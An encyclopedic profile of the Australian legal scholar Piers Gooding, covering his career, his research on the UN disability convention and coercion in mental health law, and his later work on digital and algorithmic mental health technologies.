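# Piers Gooding: career and research in disability law, mental health law and digital technology

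## Education, route into law and academic posts

Piers Gooding is an Australian legal scholar and an associate professor at La Trobe Law School in Melbourne. He works on disability law and mental health law, especially the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD), a 2006 human rights treaty. Much of this research concerns people whom psychiatrists can legally detain and treat without consent. Since about 2019 Gooding has also studied digital technology in mental health care, including software meant to predict suicide and cameras that monitor patients on hospital wards. His best-known work is a book on the treaty, *A New Era for Mental Health Law and Policy* (2017).

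### Route into law

Gooding's first degree was a BA in history and cultural studies, with first-class honours, from the University of Melbourne. eMHIC, an international network for digital mental health whose ethics and law group he co-chairs, dates that degree to 2008 and his law doctorate from Monash University, also in Melbourne, to 2014.

In an interview with Emaline Friedman for Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, Gooding described growing up near a large Victorian-era asylum and later researching it during the history degree. Its founders had utopian ideals, but over time it became a place of segregation and violence. During Gooding's childhood, a fire in a locked ward killed men with intellectual disabilities. Gooding later studied the mental health legislation in force during the asylum's last years as part of the doctorate.

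Between the two degrees, Gooding worked as a research officer for an advocacy organisation that represents the families of people in mental health services. The job involved policy research and law reform, and led to an invitation to write a PhD in Monash's law faculty. Gooding also took a break from work to travel around the United States and meet activists, including Judi Chamberlin and Leah Harris. The thesis centred on supported decision-making, which means helping people make and carry out their own decisions instead of deciding for them. The idea came from Tina Minkowitz, an American lawyer who had taken part in the CRPD negotiations. Gooding examined what it, and the CRPD more widely, meant for mental health legislation.

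Gooding had no law degree and worried that this would rule out a doctorate in a law faculty. At a disability rights conference in Melbourne, he raised this with Ron McCallum, an Australian law professor who later chaired the UN committee that interprets the CRPD. McCallum replied that nobody is better suited to law than a historian, who knows the circumstances that produced a statute. Gooding told Friedman that the remark had stayed with him. He said he calls himself a "socio-legal" scholar because he is interested in the social and political context of law. Socio-legal research studies law in that context, often using interviews and other empirical methods.

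Gooding's work is both historical and empirical. The opening chapter of his 2017 book begins with English statutes of the late thirteenth century, which let the Crown take charge of the property of people "of unsound mind". It then traces two old justifications for state power, care for those who cannot look after themselves and protection of everyone else, to the modern test of "risk of harm to self or others". For *Psychiatrists' Perceptions of Supported Decision-Making* (2015), Gooding interviewed 11 psychiatrists practising in the state of Victoria. He has also expressed some wariness about law itself, telling Friedman that the language of human rights tends to turn social problems into individual ones, and that pursuing political aims through law leaves much of the work to courts and lawyers. He still regards the CRPD as an extremely powerful resource.

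### Posts and awards

Gooding's first post after his doctorate was in Ireland. He held a research fellowship at the University of Galway's Centre for Disability Law and Policy in 2014 and 2015, according to a later profile by eMHIC. There he wrote *Querying the Call to Introduce Mental Capacity Testing to Mental Health Law* (2015) with Eilionóir Flynn, a disability law scholar at the centre. In 2015 Monash gave his doctoral thesis a Vice-Chancellor's commendation for excellence, and he was the law faculty's recipient.

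In 2015, Gooding returned to Melbourne for a joint post at Melbourne Law School and the Melbourne Social Equity Institute, an interdisciplinary research centre at the same university. He started as a postdoctoral fellow and was a senior research fellow by November 2022, when the Government of Western Australia (2022) announced him as keynote speaker at a disability event in Perth.

The institute's founding director was Bernadette McSherry, a scholar of criminal and mental health law who had run Monash's centre for law and mental health from 2010 to 2012. She became Gooding's most frequent senior collaborator. Her CV lists joint publications with him on criminal trials, alternatives to coercion and, as late as 2024, predicting terrorism. In 2023 Gooding co-edited a book of essays in McSherry's honour with Kay Wilson, Yvette Maker and Jamie Walvisch. All four editors had worked with her as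 doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

Most of Gooding's awards date from the Melbourne years. The University of Melbourne lists a 2018 visiting fellowship at the Brocher Foundation in Geneva and a 2019 Discovery Early Career Research Award from the Australian Research Council, the main federal funder of university research outside medicine. The award funds a junior scholar's own project for several years, so it gave Gooding some independence from other people's grants. The Melbourne Social Equity Institute's *Piers Gooding Receives Mozilla Fellowship* reports that a Mozilla fellowship on digital mental health also began in 2019.

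Gooding also led the Disability Law Network with Kay Wilson and Judy Bourke. Melbourne Law School set up the network so that scholars from different branches of law could share ideas and work together on disability research and teaching. The Melbourne Disability Institute's *Disability Inclusive Law and Policy Hub* credits the three with helping to shape debate on disability law reform in Australia and abroad. The network lasted more than five years, and the university has since replaced it with a larger centre under Anna Arstein-Kerslake, another of Gooding's co-authors.

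Gooding appears to have moved to La Trobe University in 2023. eMHIC's profile places him at Melbourne Law School from 2015 to 2023 and at La Trobe afterwards. Other evidence is consistent with that date but does not establish the month. He was still at Melbourne in November 2022. La Trobe's *EXPERT ALERT*, a notice offering journalists comment on the federal government's July 2024 response to a royal commission on the abuse of disabled people, lists him as an associate professor of law. He is also an honorary fellow at Melbourne, in the School of Population and Global Health rather than the law school.

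Alongside these posts, Gooding has advised international bodies including the World Health Organization, the World Psychiatric Association and the Council of Europe's bioethics committee. He has also advised the UN Special Rapporteur on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, an independent expert who reports to the UN on how states treat disabled people.

### The CRPD and its basic ideas

Nearly all of this work takes the CRPD as its starting point. Earlier human rights instruments offered disabled people little. Gooding points out in *What Do Human Rights Mean for Mental Health Law?* (2017), the first part of the book, that disability is missing from the equality clauses of the Universal Declaration of 1948 and the two UN covenants of 1966. The European Convention on Human Rights goes further, making an exception to the right to liberty for people of "unsound mind", alcoholics and vagrants.

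In 1991 the UN General Assembly adopted a set of principles on mental illness. They required informed consent to treatment, but qualified this so heavily that doctors could treat many patients without it. The World Network of Users and Survivors of Psychiatry, an organisation of people who have been through mental health services, objected that the negotiators had completely excluded service users.

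Gooding told Friedman that more than 120 disabled people's organisations took part in the CRPD talks, and that disabled people were deeply involved from the beginning. They included people with psychosocial disability, which arises when a mental health condition interacts with social and environmental barriers. Gooding writes that commentators generally agree that no earlier international legal instrument had been so participatory. He also notes a later complaint that only a narrow group of people with psychosocial disability took part. The number of organisations doesn't disprove this, since many people with a psychiatric diagnosis don't belong to any organisation.

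These groups brought the social model of disability to the talks, a model the British scholar Mike Oliver did much to promote. Under the older medical model, disability is a defect in the person to be treated. Under the social model, a person has an impairment, and disability results when that impairment meets barriers in the world around them. If someone's medication leaves them drowsy in the mornings, the problem under the medical model is the illness and its side effects, whereas under the social model a large part of the problem is an employer who insists on a nine o'clock start. A later start would remove that part. The CRPD turns the same idea into a legal duty of "reasonable accommodation", which requires states to ensure that disabled people get the adjustments they need, so long as these do not impose a disproportionate burden.

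The model fits a wheelchair user facing a staircase better than it fits a person in acute distress, where it can be hard to tell impairment from barrier. Brendan Kelly, an Irish psychiatrist, has questioned how much of mental illness the CRPD covers. Its description of disabled people refers to "long-term" impairments, which in Kelly's view probably includes someone with chronic schizophrenia but excludes someone with a single phobia. Minkowitz replied that the description is not exhaustive, and that it is enough if others see a person as disabled and treat them worse for it. On Minkowitz's reading, the treaty covers almost anyone subject to mental health legislation, because the law singles them out by diagnosis. Gooding leaves the definition open, observing that the negotiators saw no need for a detailed one and that working it out case by case has advantages.

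Article 12, on equal recognition before the law, is the part of the CRPD that matters most for this research. It requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity consists of legal standing, which is holding rights, and legal agency, which is the power to act on them. For example, a woman under financial guardianship has legal standing because she can own a house, but she lacks legal agency because she cannot sell it without her guardian.

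Legal capacity differs from mental capacity, which is a person's ability to understand and weigh a decision, and which varies from person to person and from day to day. Guardianship laws make legal capacity depend on mental capacity. If an assessor finds that someone lacks the mental capacity for a decision, a tribunal can give somebody else the legal power to make it. Mental health legislation usually doesn't require a test of mental capacity. A diagnosis and a risk of harm are enough to give a psychiatrist the power to decide.

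Lawyers call both arrangements substituted decision-making, because another person decides for the individual. Article 12 points towards an alternative by obliging states to give disabled people access to the support they may need to exercise their legal capacity. This support must come with safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, and must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences". The Australian Law Reform Commission, which advises the federal government, called support the central theme of the CRPD in *Principle 2* (2014) of its proposals for national decision-making laws. British Columbia in Canada adopted one of the first statutes on assisted decisions in 1996, and Ireland followed in 2015 with an act that offers several kinds of formal support.

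Gooding opens the book with the case of Elizabeth Farr, who, after years of hallucinations, heard voices telling her that she could enlighten all mankind by jumping from the seventh floor of a building and landing on her head in a certain way. Under Victoria's Mental Health Act of 1986, a hospital could detain someone in her condition. If the person refused medication, the authorised psychiatrist could consent in their place, which the legal scholar Neil Rees has called "clinical guardianship". A review board could examine the decision later. After discharge, a community treatment order could require the person to keep taking the medication at home, and clinicians could recall them to hospital if they stopped.

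Under supported decision-making, the same person would keep the legal power to decide. A friend, or a worker who had been through a similar crisis, might stay with them, explain the options in terms they could follow and remind them what had helped last time. The supporter might also tell the doctors what the person wanted, and help with whatever was making things worse, such as losing their home. If the person still refused a particular drug, the refusal would stand, as it would for a patient turning down chemotherapy.

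Hardly anyone thinks that bystanders should let a person jump from a window, and Gooding concedes that such cases produce "no easy answers". In his article with Flynn, he considers one possibility, the common-law doctrine of necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act done to prevent serious harm. A passer-by who drags a stranger back from a ledge can rely on necessity whether or not the stranger has a diagnosis, so the rule does not single out disabled people. It is much harder to see how necessity could justify weeks of compulsory medication once the immediate danger has passed.

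It is still disputed whether the CRPD ever permits treatment of that kind. Australia ratified the treaty in July 2008 on the understanding that it did. In 2014 the UN committee that interprets the treaty took the opposite view in a comment that *Australia's Compliance with the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2016) describes as controversial.

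## Research on the disability convention and coercion in mental health care

Gooding was working on this question before the UN committee gave its answer. His 2013 article *Supported Decision-Making* took an idea that had developed mostly in guardianship law and applied it to mental health law. When the committee's comment came out in April 2014, critics attacked both it and the wording of Article 12. *Navigating the ‘Flashing Amber Lights’ of the Right to Legal Capacity* (Gooding, 2015) listed their main concerns and responded to them, using examples from law and policy around the world. In his 2017 book, Gooding examined how a body of law that most people thought liberal and compassionate came to strike UN agencies as a violation of human rights.

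### The argument of the 2017 book

Under Britain's Mental Health Act 1959, doctors no longer had to go before a magistrate to detain a patient. Once the patient was in hospital, staff could treat them without consent, as they had been able to since the Lunacy Act of 1845. Gooding points out that informed consent was then a new idea throughout medicine. In the mid-1970s many physicians still thought it impossible to obtain and sometimes bad for the patient, and he thinks some prominent critics of the CRPD now sound much the same. The comparison is limited, because general medicine accepted informed consent but kept an exception for patients who cannot make a decision, and many of the committee's critics want to keep a similar exception.

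From the late 1970s, governments rewrote their mental health statutes in the language of rights. Tribunals began to review detentions, and the new laws required clinicians to use the least restrictive option. McSherry and the legal scholar Penelope Weller call this "rights-based legalism". It probably did some good: a study across the European Union found significantly lower rates of compulsory admission in countries that required an independent counsel, tribunal or court. But the laws still based detention on diagnosis plus risk. Of two people equally likely to hurt somebody, only the one with a diagnosis could be detained before doing anything.

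The powers also grew in some respects through community treatment orders, which reformers presented as a gentler alternative to hospital. Gooding cites three large randomised trials that did not show that the orders reduce hospital admissions or protect the people under them. By the time of the book, Victoria was using them at the highest rate per head in the world. Drawing on Australian figures, he told Friedman that between 30 and 50 per cent of people in public mental health services, particularly on hospital wards, are there involuntarily.

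More recent evidence from Queensland supports Gooding's doubts about procedural reform. Involuntary treatment increased there after a 2016 act that promoted less restrictive options. In focus groups that Wild reports in *Reasons behind the rise in involuntary psychiatric treatment*, clinicians blamed risk aversion, a lack of voluntary services, rising substance use and flaws in the act itself. These findings also suggest that repeal alone may not change practice.

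The CRPD also challenges this system through articles other than Article 12. Article 14 provides that disability "shall in no case justify a deprivation of liberty". Article 25 requires health professionals to treat disabled people on the basis of free and informed consent, and Article 19 gives disabled people a right to live in the community with the services they need to do so. Gooding stresses that these obligations go together, so a state that stopped detaining people would still have to pay for support. He notes that the same reasoning calls into question parts of criminal law, such as the rules for finding an accused person unfit to plead, because they also make an exception to the ordinary legal process on the basis of disability.

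The hardest objection is still the case of someone like Elizabeth Farr who refuses help. Gooding accepts that most people would want emergency powers for some such cases, but disputes that those powers must depend on a diagnosis, which is why he and Flynn looked to the doctrine of necessity. He also considers the harm done by having a special power available. A later chapter of the book argues that people in supposedly voluntary treatment still face the threat of compulsion, that coercion interrupts the development of decision-making skills, and that the law sidelines family and friends and gives services perverse incentives to use force.

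I would separate two claims here.

Gooding gives good reasons to use force less often and to stop basing it on a diagnosis. He does not show what should happen to a person who stays in danger for weeks and refuses all support.

Some critics would let the law override a refusal of treatment only when the person lacked mental capacity, whether the illness was schizophrenia or cancer. The Essex Autonomy Project at the University of Essex examined England's Mental Capacity Act and concluded that such a functional test complies with the CRPD. It also answered the objection that mental capacity is not objective. The CRPD committee disagrees that such a test complies, because those who failed it would still usually be people with cognitive and psychosocial disabilities. Capacity statutes also tend to require that the inability to decide come from an impairment of the mind or brain, so disability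 remains part of the legal test.

Brendan Kelly reviewed the book favourably in 2018, though his own position was more cautious. Gooding quotes him as foreseeing "significant issues" for supported decision-making in national mental health legislation.

### The dispute inside the United Nations

In a 2014 comment, the CRPD committee told governments to abolish laws that allow forced treatment and to respect disabled people's decisions "at all times, including in crisis situations". It later added that detention on the basis of impairment breaches Article 14 even where the law also requires danger to self or others. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights, took a different view in 2014, holding that disability cannot in itself justify detention but that a state may detain someone to protect them from serious harm or to prevent injury to others.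 Gooding told Friedman that the Human Rights Committee's conditions for detention, which include a chance to appeal and use of the least restrictive alternative, more or less describe existing law in most countries with mental health legislation.

The case for abolition starts from the convention's rule that disability shall "in no case" justify a deprivation of liberty. Abolitionists argue that if a danger test applies only to people with a diagnosis, detention is still based on disability, even though danger is a second criterion. The committee also pointed to a lack of evidence that forced treatment is effective and to the "deep pain and trauma" that people describe after it. Abolitionists can also point to the spread of community treatment orders, which suggests that a power legislators meant to limit can easily grow.

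On the other side, the treaty also protects the right to life, and some people who have undergone forced treatment say that it restored their integrity. Mental health statutes at least specify who may use force and allow the patient to challenge it. During the negotiations, Australia and others argued that Article 14 forbids detention based solely on disability, and Australia and Canada formally recorded that they read the treaty as allowing substituted decision-making. Governments can fairly object to being bound by a later reading they had expressly declined to accept.

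The drafting history of the CRPD does not settle whether all forced treatment has to end. Gooding, borrowing a colleague's phrase, calls the outcome a "negotiated silence", because everyone could agree to a text that left the question open. No court enforces the CRPD, and in 2017 he knew of no government willing to follow the committee fully. He told Friedman that this deadlock is why work on alternatives matters, since both sides agree that services use coercion too much.

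### Reviews of alternatives to coercion

*Alternatives to Coercion in Mental Health Settings* (2018), the first large piece of this work, covers 169 studies, including 48 reviews and other reports. The UN Office at Geneva funded it to inform a report by the Special Rapporteur on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Gooding and McSherry wrote it with Flick Grey and Cath Roper, a lived experience researcher (one who draws openly on first-hand experience of mental distress or mental health services).

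They defined coercion broadly, as the use of force or threats in mental health care, including shackling in a family home as well as detention under a statute. Legal status is a poor guide to whether a patient has been coerced. In an American study they cite of more than 1,500 patients, a significant minority of "voluntary" patients had experienced coercion, and a significant minority of "involuntary" patients believed they had freely chosen to enter hospital.

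Two years later, Gooding, McSherry and Roper published *Preventing and reducing ‘coercion’ in mental health services* (2020), a shorter account of the evidence, in a psychiatric journal. Gooding collected the literature, and all three analysed it. They searched eight databases for English-language research from 1990 to September 2018, found more than 500 relevant papers and kept 121 empirical studies. This was a scoping review, which maps a varied field without pooling results into one estimate of effect.

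Programmes that set out to reduce coercion succeeded in almost every study. Safewards, one of the better-tested, trains hospital staff to handle flashpoints such as arguments on the ward. In a randomised trial on 31 English wards, it cut conflict by an estimated 15 per cent and "containment" (measures such as restraint and seclusion) by 24 per cent, although a critic has questioned the method. In an Australian trial on 13 wards, seclusion fell by 36 per cent. A study of 349,574 admissions to 21 German hospitals found no more suicides or escapes at hospitals with an open-door policy than at the others. The study was observational, and another critic thought the researchers had classified the hospitals arbitrarily, which they denied.

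An American trial compared a locked ward with an unlocked crisis house run by people who had used mental health services. Those in the crisis house improved more and were far more satisfied. Because all 393 participants were under involuntary treatment orders, the trial provides some of the most useful evidence in the review for Gooding's larger argument. Results for advance planning, in which patients set out what they want to happen in a future crisis, were less consistent. A meta-analysis found a 23 per cent reduction in compulsory admissions, but a study of joint crisis plans in England and Wales found none.

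The closest thing to a test of abolition took place in Germany. After court rulings in 2011 and 2012 limited forced treatment to life-threatening emergencies, involuntary medication of psychiatric inpatients was illegal in one state for eight months. Martin Zinkler reported that in Heidenheim, a service covering 130,000 people, violence and other forms of coercion did not increase, and antipsychotic use fell by more than 40 per cent. But Erich Flammer and Tilman Steinert, who studied 2,644 treatment cases, found that mechanical coercion rose by over 40 per cent in one analysis, and that aggressive incidents and coercive measures both more than doubled in another. Heidenheim's staff had changed how they worked, so the effect of a ban may depend heavily on what a service does in place of forced medication.

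Similarly, seclusion fell in hospitals that received grants under a Dutch programme, but the researchers found that involuntary medication rose after they corrected for the number of involuntary patients. It is therefore unclear whether coercion fell overall. Only four of the 121 studies were designed to examine how reducing one kind of coercion affects other kinds or conflict on the ward. Most of the quantitative studies used service records, which are unlikely to capture threats.

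Gooding and colleagues counted only two adverse results and four neutral ones, and acknowledged that journals may be less likely to publish failures. Only 42 studies examined efforts explicitly designed to reduce coercion. The research seldom involved people who had experienced coercion, either as participants or as researchers, and the review left out work in other languages. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?*, a later overview of the field, describes the review as comprehensive and transparent but "essentially exploratory rather than confirmatory". That seems right, because the studies give good reason to think that many services could use much less force but do not establish that any service could stop using it entirely.

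### Common ground with psychiatrists

In January 2020 Gooding and Yvette Maker, then a colleague at the Melbourne Social Equity Institute, supplied background material to the World Psychiatric Association (WPA), an international body of psychiatric societies. Rodrigues and Herrman (2020) adapted it into *Implementing Alternatives to Coercion in Mental Health Care*, a discussion paper for a WPA taskforce whose members included McSherry.

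Rodrigues and Herrman accepted that coercion can injure and traumatise patients and may also harm the staff who use it. They also described clinicians' worries about patients who refuse treatment and intend to kill themselves or harm others. They warned that in a poor country with few trained staff, pressure to eliminate coercion before alternatives exist could put people at risk.

The taskforce was first called "Minimizing Coercion". Galderisi, who co-chaired it, recalls in *Implementing alternatives to coercion as a key component* (2023) that members came to see the argument over minimising or eliminating coercion as potentially endless. They agreed to concentrate on alternatives, and the WPA's general assembly approved a position statement on that basis in October 2020. The wording allowed people to agree even though they still disagreed about whether force is ever justified, a question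 Herrman calls "highly contested" in *The WPA programme on implementing alternatives to coercion* (2021). Gooding later co-wrote *Coercion in Psychiatry and Mental Health Care* (2024), a general overview of the subject, with the taskforce's consultant, Neeraj Gill, and two others.

McSherry, Gooding and Maker (2023), in *Human rights promotion and the ‘Geneva impasse’ in mental healthcare*, took a similar approach in legal terms. Wayne Martin and Sándor Gurbai use "Geneva impasse" to describe the split between the UN committees. The paper analysed 101 publications found in a search of ten years of English-language literature. Most were about whether compulsory treatment must end or needs tighter limits. Fewer covered the right to the highest attainable standard of mental health, and practical steps such as advance directives and human rights training for staff.

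McSherry and colleagues hoped that this approach could turn the impasse into a "Geneva pathway". It is attractive because a government can fund housing or crisis services without first deciding which committee is right. But they concede that the literature they analysed did not focus on whether such measures reduce compulsory treatment. Tribunals would also still need a rule for deciding the cases of detained patients.

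### Interviews with critics of mental health law

The state of Victoria has since commissioned research on the position that the WPA set aside. After passing a new mental health act in 2022, its government appointed a panel to review the criteria for compulsory treatment, and the panel asked for a study of what abolitionists want. In *Abolition*, Roper, Joffee-Kohn and colleagues (2026) report on interviews with 15 people in five countries, including ten in Australia. Gooding, a co-author, is credited with writing, reviewing and editing. Roper and other lived experience researchers did the interviews and analysis.

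All 15 participants considered mental health laws discriminatory and harmful, but this is weak evidence of wider opinion because the researchers had deliberately approached known critics of coercion. The participants disagreed about repeal. Some wanted governments to build housing, peer support and crisis services first, while another thought that repeal would never come if it had to wait for a better society. One pointed out that abolishing Australia's mental health acts tomorrow would make no difference to how the system works, because guardianship and medical treatment laws already restrict people's decisions. Another suggested relying on common-law rules such as necessity, which Gooding and Flynn had considered in 2015.

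A psychiatrist from Germany described running a service without coerced treatment and with its doors unlocked during the day, and said the work became easier over time. Roper and colleagues compared the interviews with a 2024 survey of 167 European experts on reducing coercion, about a third of whom thought coercion could be abolished.

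## The turn to digital and algorithmic technology

Gooding's work on coercion led him to study digital technology. In eMHPrac's *Algorithms, Chatbots and Big Tech*, a 2023 podcast for health practitioners, he recalled that around 2018 digital tools were spreading through mental health services while legal scholars paid them little attention. He wrote an article to map the field and applied for funding. Then the pandemic moved many services online, and he began to see a new legal or ethical problem in the news almost every month.

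The two subjects share a concern with the risk of harm, which mental health legislation uses as a basis for detention. Developers of the new software often promise to detect that risk earlier, for example by predicting who will attempt suicide or become psychotic. In his interview with Friedman, Gooding asked what use such a prediction is if the usual responses follow it.

Suppose a program correctly warns a clinic that a patient will probably be suicidal by the weekend. The warning may save a life if the clinic has someone available to visit. But if the clinic can only call the police or arrange an involuntary admission, the warning only hastens the kind of intervention that Gooding looked for ways to avoid in his earlier reviews. He also feared that prediction would worsen an existing obsession with risk. He mentioned reports that authorities in Florida compared students' use of mental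 health services with their social media posts and gave the results to police to try to prevent gun violence.

More accurate software would not resolve this concern, because it is about what happens after the alert. But prediction does not necessarily increase coercion. Some research on advance planning found fewer compulsory admissions, and an early warning might have a similar effect if the service can offer voluntary help.

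### The first map and the Mozilla fellowship

*Mapping the rise of digital mental health technologies* (Gooding, 2019) surveys established and experimental tools. According to a summary in Mad in America, Gooding grouped them by who uses them, whereas industry maps tend to group them by technical function. Service users have peer forums and self-diagnosis apps, clinicians have electronic records and decision aids, and managers have software that checks whether home visits took place. Another group covers companies and agencies that store or trade the data.

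The grouping helps because each kind of user raises different legal questions. A self-help app mainly raises questions of privacy and consumer protection, whereas a government system that monitors care must also meet administrative law standards of fairness and transparency. Data can also move from one setting to another. Gooding's example was the Toronto police, who released records of mental health incidents and suicide attempts to a national police database. The records reached US border officials, who refused entry to several Canadians.

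The Mozilla fellowship began on 1 October 2019. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, chose 29 fellows to work on a healthier internet and more trustworthy AI. The Melbourne Social Equity Institute announced that Gooding would focus on AI-based suicide alerts and "digital phenotyping", the practice of inferring a person's mental state from data such as their typing, sleep or movements. He said at the time that the people companies design these technologies for were often missing from the discussion.

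### The 2021 review with Timothy Kariotis

Gooding tested that impression with Timothy Kariotis of the Melbourne School of Government in *Ethics and Law in Research on Algorithmic and Data-Driven Technology* (2021). They examined how researchers were using algorithmic and data-driven technologies in mental health care and how much those researchers discussed law and ethics. The term covered AI, machine learning and similar automation that processes large amounts of personal data. They searched three databases, including one for computer science, and narrowed 1,078 papers to 132 that applied such a technology.

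| Technology | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 53 | Detecting depression from posts on Twitter, Reddit or Facebook |
| Smartphones | 37 | Questionnaires in apps; automatic collection of sleep, movement and location data |
| Other sensors | 20 | Fitness trackers, smart-home devices, monitors for hospital patients |
| Chatbots | 5 | Online support for people in distress or those caring for them |
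| Miscellaneous | 17 | Video-game data, facial expressions |

Detecting or diagnosing mental health conditions was the most common purpose, with 57 papers. Another 49 concerned prognosis, treatment or support. Nearly all the projects were pilots or early explorations, and many computer scientists were guessing how a service might eventually use their work.

Only 20 of the 132 papers discussed ethics. Ten had a section on it, and the other ten mentioned it more broadly, some in only a sentence or two. Privacy came up far more often, but mostly as a matter of handling research data. For example, 26 papers described removing or disguising personal information. Few authors considered whether people would consent to the tools in ordinary use. Several social media studies had no ethics review because the posts were public. One team recruited video-game players to help train software to predict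 psychological disorders, and had no ethics approval because their technology university had no committee for research on people.

Only four papers, or 3 per cent, substantially involved people with lived experience in the design, evaluation or use of the technology, beyond taking part as research subjects. Gooding and Kariotis thought this lack of involvement made it easier for researchers to overlook the risks. It is also relevant to what they called algorithmic accountability, which in its narrower sense means being able to explain and challenge an automated decision. They drew on the legal scholar Frank Pasquale for a broader sense, which includes asking whether anyone should build a given system and who should control it. For a therapy app, the narrower concern might be whether it works for people with different accents, and the broader one whether it is replacing skilled therapists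 with cheap software.

They also warned of techno-solutionism, treating a social or political problem as one that technology alone can fix. Gooding told Friedman that some biological psychiatry has the same fault when it relies on medication to resolve problems that are partly social and personal.

The counts are limited because Gooding and Kariotis selected papers by title and abstract, considered only work in English, and missed some relevant search terms. The counts may also leave out cases where researchers raised ethical issues with a committee, or consulted service users, but did not report it.

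The review is also dated. Its search ended in February 2020, before the pandemic moved so much care online and before chatbots built on large language models became common, so its five chatbot papers can't support conclusions about chatbots today.

Newer reviews give a mixed picture. *Applications of Large Language Models in the Field of Suicide Prevention*, a review from January 2025, found that 14 of 43 studies discussed ethics, not counting passing mentions. That is about a third, against 15 per cent in the earlier review, although the two covered different technologies. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a body of work on the ethics of chatbot therapists. But *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, a 2026 review of 20 studies, found only three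 that mentioned potential harms, even briefly. None had systematically checked whether its chatbot was safe for users at high risk.

Involving service users is now less rare than the figure of four papers suggests. Fisher, Jervis and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement of people with lived experience in the design and development*, found 29 studies that reported it, but they looked only for studies that did, so their count does not show how common it is. Just, Van der Eycken and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration and co-design between research experts and experts with lived experience*, describe a project in which people with lived experience helped to design an AI tool for assessing the risk of relapse in psychosis, the kind of prediction that worried Gooding.

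### *Digital Futures in Mind*

*Digital Futures in Mind* (Gooding, Brown and colleagues, 2022) looked at tools already in use. Most of its nine authors had first-hand experience of distress, disability or mental health services. They included Leah Harris, one of the activists Gooding had met in the United States. Gooding coordinated the project and led the drafting with Simon Katterl, who has continued to write with him. All nine wrote the recommendations together.

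One of the report's cases is Vastaamo, a company whose therapy records hackers stole in Finland, which was supposed to have some of the best rules on health data in the world. *Themes for Responsible Public Governance*, the second part of the report, describes how around 30,000 people received ransom demands by email, many asking for €200 in bitcoin to keep their therapy notes private. The records included suicide attempts and details of sexuality that patients had hidden from their families.

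The chapter *Digitising Involuntary Psychiatric Intervention and Other Coercive Measures* covers Facebook's suicide alerts, the example closest to Gooding's question about prediction. Facebook used software to detect posts that expressed suicidal intent. In 2018 it reported more than 1,000 "wellness checks", in which it had first responders, apparently police, sent to a user. Some of those visits may have saved lives, but Facebook had published no research on how accurate or effective the system was. A police visit can also be dangerous. The chapter cites figures showing that police in the United States killed 1,362 people with mental health issues between 2015 and August 2020.

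The same chapter describes Serenity Integrated Mentoring, a scheme in England that marked some people as "high intensity users" of emergency services. Police officers contacted them regularly to discourage calls considered unnecessary under the scheme. One doctor described having to send away a patient who had attempted suicide several times, because she was on the scheme. The Royal College of Psychiatrists reported that some people who continued to harm themselves or seek help faced prosecution and prison. The harm came from sharing records and from what officials did with them, neither of which required advanced AI.

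Gooding and colleagues deliberately chose cases of harm because they thought plenty of material already promoted the benefits. The cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Gooding later told eMHPrac that disasters on this scale are very uncommon.

*Rising Automation in Mental Health* also acknowledges that remote therapy can help people who live far from a clinic, and that anonymous services may suit a gay teenager in a small town or a woman with a violent partner. Some of the good examples come from service users. *Elevating the Perspective of People with Lived Experience of Extreme Distress* describes CommonGround, a program that the psychologist Patricia Deegan developed from her own experience of services. Patients use it in the waiting room, with help from a peer worker, to set out their values and preferences before they see the doctor. In Kenya, more than 200 people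 belong to a volunteer network that gives crisis support through an ordinary messaging service.

*What Recommendations Does the Report Make?* lists eleven recommendations. The report calls for people with lived experience to take part from the earliest stage, with payment and real power over decisions. It recommends that government funding depend on strong evidence of safety and efficacy, and that the law prohibit systems that cause unacceptable harm. It also calls for an immediate end to any algorithmic intervention that significantly affects someone's life without their free and informed consent.

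This last demand extends the argument about forced treatment to software and raises the same difficulty. Someone who has just posted a suicide note is unlikely to agree to an alert. A platform could ask users in advance, but many of those at risk would never have answered. The legal scholar Mason Marks, whom the authors cite, suggests giving users a clear chance to opt out. That would cover more people, but some would be included without having made a choice. The authors also acknowledge that they are not a representative body and that they all live in high-income countries.

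### "Digitising the Mental Health Act"

*Digitising The Mental Health Act* (Gooding, 2024) examines the use of technology in the legal process of detention. Gooding found that in England and Wales during the pandemic, doctors assessed people for detention by video and tribunals heard cases remotely. Private companies also built platforms for organising the assessments. These changes were more mundane than the prediction that opens the chapter, taken from an industry publication, in which a patient goes to hospital with a broken arm and leaves with a compulsory psychiatry session because software has flagged a suicide risk.

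The Mental Health Act requires a doctor to have "personally examined" the patient, and in 2021 the High Court ruled that a video call was not enough. Mad in America's *Researcher Warns of Abuse and Coercion With ‘App-ification’ of Mental Health Services* summarises research in which remote tribunal hearings did not seem to affect discharge rates, although about 60 per cent of respondents in one survey had experienced technical problems.

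Gooding was more concerned about the platforms. Before a hospital can detain someone, a social worker or similar professional has to find doctors to assess them. S12 Solutions, an app that three quarters of England's mental health trusts were using, lists available doctors and handles their payment claims. One health service chief executive called it the "Uber" of finding doctors. The app can save time while a person in crisis is waiting, and small pilot evaluations appear to support the claims made for such platforms. Critics worry that staff will book whichever doctor is most convenient instead of one who knows the patient.

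Gooding argues that these platforms have less obvious oversight than video assessments and tribunals. This is plausible, since a patient can ask a court whether a video assessment was lawful but would find it much harder to challenge an app for making one doctor easier to book than another. He therefore recommends safeguards when public bodies buy or commission the service. The case for these safeguards is based more on potential harm than on measured harm from S12 Solutions.

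### Apps, chatbots and existing law

On 11 January 2023, Gooding and Mental Health Europe, a network of service users, families and professionals, brought together 14 experts for two hours to discuss EU law. Gooding wrote up the meeting with Francesca Centola and David Clifford in Mental Health Europe's *Growing Digital Ecosystems for Mental Health Support for People and Society*. Some service users were hopeful about digital technology. Others thought it would make existing abuses worse, and some feared that records would reach police or border agencies. One example of techno-solutionism from the discussion was an app to reduce fear, which can do little for someone who is afraid because they live with an abuser.

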